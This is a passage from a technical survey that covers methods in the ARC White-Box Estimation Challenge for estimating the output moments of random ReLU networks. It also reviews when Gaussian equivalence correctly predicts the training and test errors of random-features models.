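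jamesrahenry's updated *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) cites another set of measurements, by a team called Puffi, in which the error grew as the depth to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. These are close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4. The faster growth in hyojun_kwon's last doubling suggests that the law may become too optimistic when L/n is as large as 1/8.

Perfect means and covariances would not have been enough to clearly beat sampling. When the entrant keenanpepper supplied the true values at every layer, the only remaining error came from the Gaussian assumption at the last activation function. The mean squared error was still 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly higher than that of plain sampling with the full budget.

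Some entrants had concluded that adding the third cumulant to this last step made the estimate worse. According to the survey, several of these results came from a sign error in the κ₃ term. With the correct sign and the true cumulants, the correction reduced the error about tenfold.

### Why sampling led at 32 layers

The budget was large enough to run about 65,000 inputs through the network, and sampling error does not accumulate from layer to layer. Depth reduces this error, because the outputs of a deep ReLU network vary little from input to input. One entrant estimated from calibration that the variance over inputs was about 0.04 per final neuron. Dividing by 65,000 gives an expected sampling error of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, in line with the measured error.

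Covariance propagation uses only about 1.4% of the same budget but cannot use the rest. The factorised third-order algorithm would need about twice the budget.

Covariance propagation and sampling are much closer in accuracy when they use equal compute. The survey's author, jamesrahenry, compared covariance propagation with sampling that used two inputs per neuron in a layer, or 512 inputs at width 256. The two methods were about equally accurate at 32 layers. The depth at which sampling became more accurate rose with width, from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

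Entrants then improved on plain sampling by choosing the inputs carefully. A bias-free ReLU network's output scales with the length of its input, so only the direction needs sampling. Several entrants used the same 66,048 directions, which form 129 sets, each containing 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites. The cosine between any two directions from different sets is ±1/16. Because of this even spacing, averaging any polynomial of degree up to five over these directions gives its exact average over all directions.

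skye_nygaard (2026) used these directions in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* and reached a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for random inputs. The mean-field recursion helps explain the gain. Averaged over network weights, the squared error of any fixed set of directions depends only on the angles between them, and the correlation map gives each angle's contribution. The entrant kaileh57 used this to prove that, at infinite width, no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative cubature weights can improve on this result by more than about 0.02%.

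Gaussian approximations still saved computation. A quick pass estimated each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Neurons with a mean more than three standard deviations below zero were almost always off, so the program could skip them. Those with a mean equally far above zero were almost always on, so the program could treat them as linear.

Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined both approaches and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Their program ran the fixed directions through the network and calculated the means at the ninth layer from cumulants, which are still accurate at that depth. The difference between the two results showed how unrepresentative the chosen directions were for that network. The program predicted how this difference would affect the last layer and subtracted part of the predicted effect, which lowered the final error by 17.6% in the team's tests.

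AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low errors from the Phase 1 leaderboard. The best remaining entry had a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the error from the fixed directions. Its author had not published the method by the August survey.

### A wider and shallower network

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirmed that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations of sampling. The organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the depth-to-width ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, but the budget still allowed about 65,000 samples.

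The ranking of the methods reversed. The entrant 504aldo published a third-order program with an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 27 times smaller than the error from sampling with the full budget.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| L/n | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Error of plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error of third-order propagation | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

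The Phase 1 figure for third-order propagation follows from Team Puffi's tests. Relative to sampling, third-order propagation went from about 18 times worse to 27 times better, a roughly 500-fold improvement. The conjectured (L/n)³ law predicts a factor of 8³ = 512. The figures come from different teams, programs and sets of networks, so the close agreement is partly luck, but they support the conjecture.

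In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo reports that the original factorised algorithm would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7. Rearranging the calculation reduced it to half the budget, and an approximate fourth-order correction then halved the error. Later versions used a quarter of the budget, with an error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo estimates that their score was about 200 times better than that of sampling.

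The program's unsuccessful variants show which cumulants matter:

- Correcting covariance propagation for the skewness of individual neurons left the error at about 4 × 10⁻⁶, no better than without the correction. The third cumulants between different neurons are essential, as the count of terms suggested.
- Keeping only the third cumulants created in the latest four layers raised the error to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Non-Gaussianity from early layers therefore still affects the output after many more layers.
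- Ignoring skewness at the last layer alone made the error ten times larger.

Mixing covariance propagation with sampling helped much less. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weighted the two estimates 0.75 and 0.25 and improved its baseline score by about 25%.

Some of 504aldo's gain came from constants fitted to eight of the public networks, including one for each layer in the fourth-order correction. These constants, like the factor 0.9921 from the first phase, may not carry over to other widths and depths. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely on fine-tuned constants or heavy sampling, because that prize aims to improve understanding of the problem.

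The networks in Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, were still wide relative to their depth. ARC lists the case where depth grows in proportion to width as an open problem. In that case the depth-to-width ratio L/n stays fixed as the network grows, so the conjectured error bound does not shrink.

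## Replacing random features by Gaussian ones when a readout is trained

When every layer is trained, the weights can align with directions in which the data are far from Gaussian. A random features model reduces this risk because only its linear readout is trained. Gaussian equivalence predicts the model's training and test error by replacing the features with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. Averages are over inputs, with one draw of the hidden weights held fixed, unless stated otherwise.

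Suppose there are m training examples, each an input x with a label y. A hidden layer of n neurons turns x into the features φ(w₁·x), …, φ(wₙ·x), and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features with readout weights θ. Training finds the θ that minimises the average loss on the examples plus a penalty, (λ/2)|θ|². If the loss is the squared error, this is ridge regression, and θ has an explicit formula. Classifiers often use the logistic or hinge loss instead, which mainly penalise predictions with the wrong sign. The test error is the average loss on new inputs, and its loss may differ from the training loss. For example, it may be the fraction of inputs classified wrongly.

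### A constant, a linear part and noise

Let x be a standard Gaussian vector and let w have length 1, so that z = w·x is a standard Gaussian number. The first two terms of the Hermite expansion split a feature into

φ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + r(z),

where the remainder r(z) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with z. The coefficients, together with the standard deviation μ* of the remainder, are

μ₀ = E[φ(z)],  μ₁ = E[zφ(z)],  μ*² = E[φ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

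For ReLU, μ₀ is 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Since z·ReLU(z) equals z² for positive z and zero otherwise, μ₁ is half of E(z²), or 0.5. The mean square is also 0.5, and subtracting μ₀² and μ₁² gives μ*² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091, so μ* = 0.301. The linear part accounts for 73% of a ReLU feature's variance. For tanh, μ₀, μ₁ and μ* are 0, 0.606 and 0.166, and the linear part accounts for 93%.

Gaussian equivalence replaces the feature with

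μ₀ + μ₁ w·x + μ* g,

where g is a new standard Gaussian number for every neuron and every input.

The remainder is determined by x, but it acts like noise for two reasons. One is that the remainders of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. If two weight vectors have cosine ρ, the covariance of the linear parts is μ₁²ρ, while the covariance of the remainders starts at order ρ². With 1,000 input coordinates, ρ is typically about 0.03, and for ReLU these covariances are about 0.008 and 0.00008. Because ρ² is never negative, the remainders' covariances add up over many neurons, but only along the direction in which all features rise and fall together, which the theory absorbs into the constant term.

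The other reason is a shortage of data. The remainder consists of quadratic and higher polynomials in x, and a quadratic function of 1,000 coordinates has 500,500 coefficients of degree two. A readout with a few thousand features and a few thousand examples cannot determine them. For the same reason, the readout cannot learn the non-linear part of the target, which acts like noise in the labels.

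So the activation function does not help on such data. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, contrast this with real data, where random features often beat linear models.

### What has to match

The readout depends on how each feature varies with the target, as well as on the features themselves. Wen and colleagues write the label as a function of a low-dimensional signal plus independent noise, so the Gaussian version must match the joint mean and covariance of the signal and all n features. For example, if the signal is u·x for a fixed unit vector u, its covariance with feature j is μ₁ wⱼ·u. These covariances depend on the hidden weights, so each draw of the network has its own Gaussian version, although the resulting errors are nearly the same for almost every draw.

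Whether the Gaussian equivalence holds can depend on which quantity we treat as the signal. Suppose the label is the sign of (u·x)² − 1. If we treat (u·x)² − 1 as the signal, the Gaussian version replaces a skewed quantity with a symmetric one and gives the wrong errors. If we instead treat u·x, which is already Gaussian, as the signal and include the squaring in the label function, the equivalence holds when m, n and d grow in proportion.

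In the standard setting, also called linear scaling, the numbers of input coordinates, features and examples grow in proportion, for example 1,000 coordinates, 2,000 features and 3,000 examples. In the Gaussian process limit, by contrast, the width goes to infinity while the number of inputs stays fixed. Under linear scaling the network is too narrow for the infinite-width theory to give its training and test errors, but we can still calculate them, because for Gaussian features they follow from a few equations in a few unknowns.

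### Why the central limit theorem is not enough

For a fixed θ with many small entries, the prediction is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian by a central limit theorem. But if θ has only one non-zero entry, the prediction is the output of a single ReLU neuron, which is zero half the time and therefore not Gaussian. Training chooses θ using the examples, so a theorem about a θ fixed in advance does not rule out that training chooses one whose predictions are far from Gaussian.

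Wen and colleagues describe the standard way around this, which has three steps:

1. Define a set of allowed readouts, and bound the distance between the prediction and its Gaussian version for every θ in the set at once.
2. Prove that the trained θ almost certainly lies in this set, for both the real and the Gaussian features.
3. Replace the training examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and show that all m replacements together hardly change the minimum of the training objective.

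This is enough for the training error, but the test error is harder to handle because two quite different readouts can have almost the same training error. A common trick is to add τ times the test error to the training objective, where τ is small. The derivative of the minimum value with respect to τ, at τ = 0, is exactly the test error of the trained readout. If the minimum value is the same for real and Gaussian features at every small τ, the test errors must agree too. This argument requires the objective to curve upward enough around its minimum, so theorems about test error carry extra conditions.

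### Images from a trained generator

Standard Gaussian inputs are a poor model of photographs. Goldt and colleagues therefore used inputs from generators, networks that turn a Gaussian latent vector into an image. A second network with random weights, the teacher, computed each label from the latent vector. The equivalence requires only that the pre-activations of the teacher and of the network that learns from it be jointly Gaussian, so the images need not be Gaussian.

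The theorem behind the error bound described earlier covers only one-layer generators. It allows a small group of pixels to depend strongly on one another, which earlier results did not. The conditions are stricter when the generator's activation function has a non-zero quadratic Hermite coefficient, as ReLU does. With random generator weights, for example, the theorem then also requires the learner's weights to average nearly zero. Otherwise the quadratic parts of many pixels add up instead of cancelling.

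Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence also holds for deep generators and for trained weights, and they tested this in two ways. In the first test, a network with two hidden neurons trained on a new image at every step. The theory predicted its test error throughout training from the covariances between pixels and those between pixels and latent variables. The predictions closely matched a single training run on images from a generator with about 6.3 million parameters, itself trained on CIFAR-10. In the second test, logistic regression on random features classified images from a generator trained on greyscale CIFAR-100 images. The predicted test error agreed with simulations for several numbers of features and a range of sample sizes.

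These results are impressive for a theory that uses only covariances, but the labels came from random directions in the latent space, not from the content of the images. That probably also explains why the two hidden neurons kept Gaussian pre-activations even though their weights were being trained, whereas networks trained on real image labels develop strongly non-Gaussian edge detectors.

### Several random hidden layers

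The same replacement works layer by layer in a deep network with random hidden weights. Schröder, Cui and colleagues, in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, replace each hidden layer with a linear layer plus independent noise. If r is the variance of the layer's pre-activations, the two coefficients are

κ₁ = E[zφ(z)]/r,  κ*² = E[φ(z)²] − rκ₁²,

where z is Gaussian with mean zero and variance r. The variance r follows the mean-field variance recursion without biases, so the infinite-width theory supplies the coefficients even though these networks are not infinitely wide relative to their inputs.

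Each layer adds noise, so the share of a feature's variance that is linear in the input falls with depth. With the mean-zero version of ReLU and pre-activations of variance 1, this share is 73% after one layer, 21% after five and 4.5% after ten. For tanh at the same variance, it is 49% after ten. Each layer multiplies the share by about 0.73 for ReLU and 0.93 for tanh. This factor is the slope of the correlation map at c = 0, as expected for high-dimensional inputs that are nearly orthogonal to each other.

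Schröder and colleagues proved the equivalence for ridge regression when the target is itself a linear readout of the same random hidden layers, plus noise. They assumed that the activation functions have mean zero under the Gaussian distribution of their inputs. The equivalence remains a conjecture for other convex losses and for targets with a different architecture. However, simulations of ridge and logistic regression with two hidden layers agreed very well with it.

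The extra noise in the features is not always harmful, because it acts partly like a penalty on large readout weights. The test error of ridge regression can peak where the number of examples equals the input dimension, and again where it equals the number of features. Schröder and colleagues compared networks with one to six hidden layers and found that extra depth flattened the first peak when the activation function was a clipped straight line, and the second when it was tanh.

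Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, proved a deep version for more general losses and penalties. They hold the inputs fixed, average over the random weights and replace neurons one at a time rather than examples. The inputs must have nearly equal lengths and be nearly orthogonal. A random layer's outputs then have the same properties, so the argument also applies to the next layer. For a fixed number of layers, the resulting difference in training error shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

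The theorem requires an odd activation function such as tanh, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z). Plain ReLU is not odd, and by the correlation map it turns inputs at right angles into signals with a correlation of 0.318, so the first layer's outputs no longer meet the condition for the second. The penalty must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as the ridge penalty does.

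One use of Gaussian equivalence is compressing networks. A 2025 result shows that a large random features model has the same test error when each hidden weight is reduced to its sign, which takes one bit, and the readout keeps its full precision. The formula above makes this plausible. Suitably scaled random signs have the same mean and variance as Gaussian weights, and if x is Gaussian then w·x is Gaussian for any w, so μ₀, μ₁ and μ* stay the same.

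### When samples and features grow as d²

Linear scaling leaves too little data to learn anything quadratic. Wen and colleagues study quadratic scaling, in which the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion to d². With d = 50 input coordinates, a quadratic function has 1,275 coefficients of degree two, and 1,250 examples are enough to learn a good deal about them. At this scaling, the quadratic part of each feature no longer acts like noise.

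One comparison used two targets, each the sum of a constant, a quadratic part and a cubic part, with each part the same size in both targets. The first had random coefficients spread over all the quadratic and cubic terms, and the second was a single-index target, which depends on x only through one projection u·x. Both have the same Gaussian version, so their predicted errors are the same. For the random target, the predictions were right whether training used squared or hinge loss, and whether testing measured squared error or the fraction of wrong labels. For the single-index target, they were right only when training and testing both used squared loss.

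A simpler model shows where the difference comes from. Let the features be all the quadratic terms, (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and xᵢxⱼ for each pair. These have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. Any target that is a weighted sum of them becomes, after a rotation of the input,

b₁(g₁² − 1)/√2 + … + b_d(g_d² − 1)/√2,

where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians and the bᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients. Choose the scale so that the squares of the bᵢ add up to 1, which gives the target variance 1.

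If all the bᵢ are small, the target is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian. For a single-index target, only one bᵢ is non-zero, and the target is (s² − 1)/√2 with s = u·x. This is never below −0.71, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is below −0.71 about 24% of the time.

Ridge regression recovers part of the target and adds an error:

prediction = a × target + e × G.

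The error comes from a matrix with no dominant eigenvalue, so G is close to a standard Gaussian independent of the target, whichever target we chose. Suppose a = 0.8 and e = 0.4. The mean squared error is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4² = 0.20 in both cases, because it depends only on variances and covariances. The fraction of inputs for which the prediction has the wrong sign is different:

| Target | Mean squared error | Wrong sign |
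|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, or spread over many directions | 0.20 | 14.8% |
| (s² − 1)/√2, one direction | 0.20 | 16.8% |

The single-index target is close to zero more often, where a small error is enough to flip the sign. A non-quadratic loss causes a similar problem during training, because the trained θ then depends on the whole shape of the distribution. The Gaussian replacement can then give the wrong value even for the squared test error.

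The repair is to leave the important direction as it is. For a target that depends on s = u·x, the corrected version of feature j is

μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·u)s + ½m₂(wⱼ·u)²(s² − 1) + Gaussian part,

where m₂ = E[φ(z)(z² − 1)] and the Gaussian part is independent of s. Wen and colleagues call this the conditional Gaussian equivalent. A target that depends on k directions needs k(k + 1)/2 quadratic terms of this kind, so three directions need six. Everything else in the model stays Gaussian, and the equations for the errors remain solvable.

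They proved that this version gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, so it does not cover ReLU, but simulations with ReLU agreed with the corrected theory. If the numbers of examples and features grow faster than d², the Gaussian version also needs higher-order corrections.

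The difference matters in classification. When labels equal the sign of s² − 1, two parallel planes at s = ±1 separate the classes, and no linear classifier can represent this boundary. A random features model with 30 input coordinates and 2,250 examples learned an approximation to both planes, and the corrected theory predicted how often the model chose each class along a line across them. The purely Gaussian version also wrongly predicts how many features the model needs to fit every training label.

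The uncorrected version is still correct when the signal has no linear part in x, and when its quadratic and higher parts are spread over many directions. Few targets of practical interest seem likely to meet both conditions, since a label that depends on only a few input directions does not.

### Clusters with different variances

In the cases so far, either the features came from Gaussian inputs or the target was unrelated to the structure of the data. In *Are Gaussian Data All You Need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) asked when a single Gaussian can replace inputs that form several Gaussian clusters. They trained linear models on labels that depended on one direction in the input space. They derived their formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not rigorous.

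A single Gaussian can replace the clusters if they all have the same covariance, the target direction is uncorrelated with their means, and the loss treats positive and negative labels alike. A random target direction in high dimensions meets the second condition. The equivalence fails when the clusters' covariances differ strongly or the target direction correlates with their means.

We can work out an extreme case of unequal covariances by hand. The input is the earlier one, which is zero half the time and √2 times a standard Gaussian vector otherwise. The labels are a linear function of x plus noise of variance Δ, and we fit them by least squares without a penalty, using three examples per input coordinate. Half of the examples have zero input, so they contain no information about the weights.

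| | Single Gaussian | Half of the inputs blank |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.67Δ | 0.67Δ |
| Test error | 1.5Δ | 2Δ |

The training errors agree because fitting d weights to m examples leaves an average error of Δ(1 − d/m) for any inputs that determine the weights. The test error is higher with the blanks because the examples then determine the weights less precisely. Both losses are squared, so squared error alone does not guarantee the equivalence. The inputs must also have nearly constant length, as was required for random projections.

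Pesce and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. They passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 through random features and gave the images artificial labels from a random target direction. Both training and test errors followed the single-Gaussian prediction. When they used the raw CIFAR-10 images instead, or processed them with a wavelet transform or orthogonal random projections, only the training error followed the prediction. They suggest that the random features made the clusters' covariances more alike.

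Giving each cluster its own Gaussian fixes the problem, as it does for untrained networks. Pesce and colleagues do this in their formulas, but it requires solving more equations.

### Targets that line up with the clusters

For a target that correlates with the cluster means, the size of the failure depends on the Gaussian used for comparison. Pesce and colleagues give an exact formula for ridge regression on two clusters with means on opposite sides of zero and unit variance in every direction. Suppose the separation doubles the variance along the line between the clusters, the target points along that line, and the labels have no noise. With 1.2 examples per input coordinate and a penalty of 0.7, the formula gives errors 11% lower than for a standard Gaussian.

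But a standard Gaussian has the covariance of one cluster, not of the whole data set. The usual formula for ridge regression on Gaussian data gives exactly the corrected result if the covariance includes the spread between the clusters. So for squared losses, this failure comes from omitting that spread, not from the non-Gaussian shape of the data.

With the logistic loss, Gaussian features with the same full covariance do not generally give the same errors as the original features. If a predictor uses the direction between the clusters, the distribution of its outputs has two humps instead of one, and the average of a non-quadratic loss depends on that shape. Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between the target and the cluster means made the errors of both ridge and logistic regression differ from those of the Gaussian approximation. For ridge regression with more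 examples than input coordinates, this difference disappeared as the penalty went to zero.

### A dominant direction that predicts the label

Demir and Doğan return to Gaussian inputs and linear scaling, but give one direction a much larger variance than the rest. The label depends on a direction that may or may not align with the high-variance one. This is closer to real data, where the directions with the most variance often help predict the label.

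Whether Gaussian features can replace the random ones depends on the correlation η between a neuron's pre-activation and the projection on which the label depends. The order-k terms in the Hermite expansions of the activation and label functions contribute an amount proportional to ηᵏ to the covariance between feature and label. If the input has d coordinates and equal variance in all directions, η is typically 1/√d, and only the linear term remains in the limit. For d = 400, η is about 0.05. If one direction has 21 times the variance of the others and the label depends only on that direction, η rises to about 0.22. The increase multiplies the squared contribution of the quadratic terms by 400, so they are no longer negligible.

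With a dominant direction of this size, random features can beat every linear model. Demir and Doğan compared the best linear activation function with the best cubic one in this setting. The two had nearly the same test error when the cosine between the dominant direction and the label's direction was below 0.3, but the cubic one was clearly better when the cosine was above 0.6.

Whether a model benefits from the non-linearity also depends on both its activation function and the target, because a Hermite term contributes only if both contain it. ReLU has a quadratic term but no cubic one, while tanh has a cubic term but no quadratic one. ReLU features therefore benefit when the label is a ReLU function of its direction, but not when it is a tanh function, and the reverse holds for tanh features.

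The formula with only a linear part and noise fails here because it gives the wrong covariances between the features and the label. For ridge regression, Demir and Doğan proved that two activation functions still give the same errors whenever the covariances among the features, and between the features and the label, are the same for both. They therefore keep more Hermite terms before treating the rest as noise. If η is at most of order d^(−1/l), terms up to order l − 1 are enough. Terms up to cubic order suffice in the range that the theorem covers, where the variance of the dominant direction grows more slowly than √d. The proof assumes odd activation functions, although the predictions also held for ReLU in their experiments.

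They tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 random features and 4,000 training images. They mixed true labels with random ones to vary how strongly the labels depended on the images. The gap between the random features model and its linear-plus-noise version, the simplest form of Gaussian equivalence, grew with this dependence. It was largest for the true labels, which are the ones people want to predict. The polynomial version stayed accurate throughout.

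### Which predictions are safe

The safest case is linear scaling with inputs of nearly equal length and no dominant direction. The equivalence then holds for both training and test error, for many convex losses, and for targets that depend on a few directions. The proofs mostly assume odd activation functions, and for ReLU the evidence comes largely from simulations. Outside this case, the answer depends on the loss and the target:

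| Setting | Where a single Gaussian is still right | Repair elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and features grow as d², target depends on a few directions | Training and test losses both squared | Keep those directions and their products non-Gaussian |
| Clusters or inputs of very different sizes | Training error of unpenalised least squares with a linear target | One Gaussian for each cluster or size |
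| Target correlated with cluster means | Squared losses, if the covariance includes the spread between clusters | One Gaussian for each cluster |
| Dominant direction that predicts the label | Squared losses, if the covariances with the label are exact | Add quadratic and cubic terms to the linear formula |

Someone with a trained model can also check the equivalence by plotting a histogram of the model's predictions on new inputs. Wen and colleagues found a nearly Gaussian histogram for the random target and a clearly skewed one for the single-index target. A skewed or two-humped histogram rules out the equivalence for the full distribution of predictions, so an error rate from the Gaussian formula would be suspect even if the mean squared error agreed. A Gaussian-looking histogram does not establish the equivalence, because the predictions and the signal must be jointly Gaussian.
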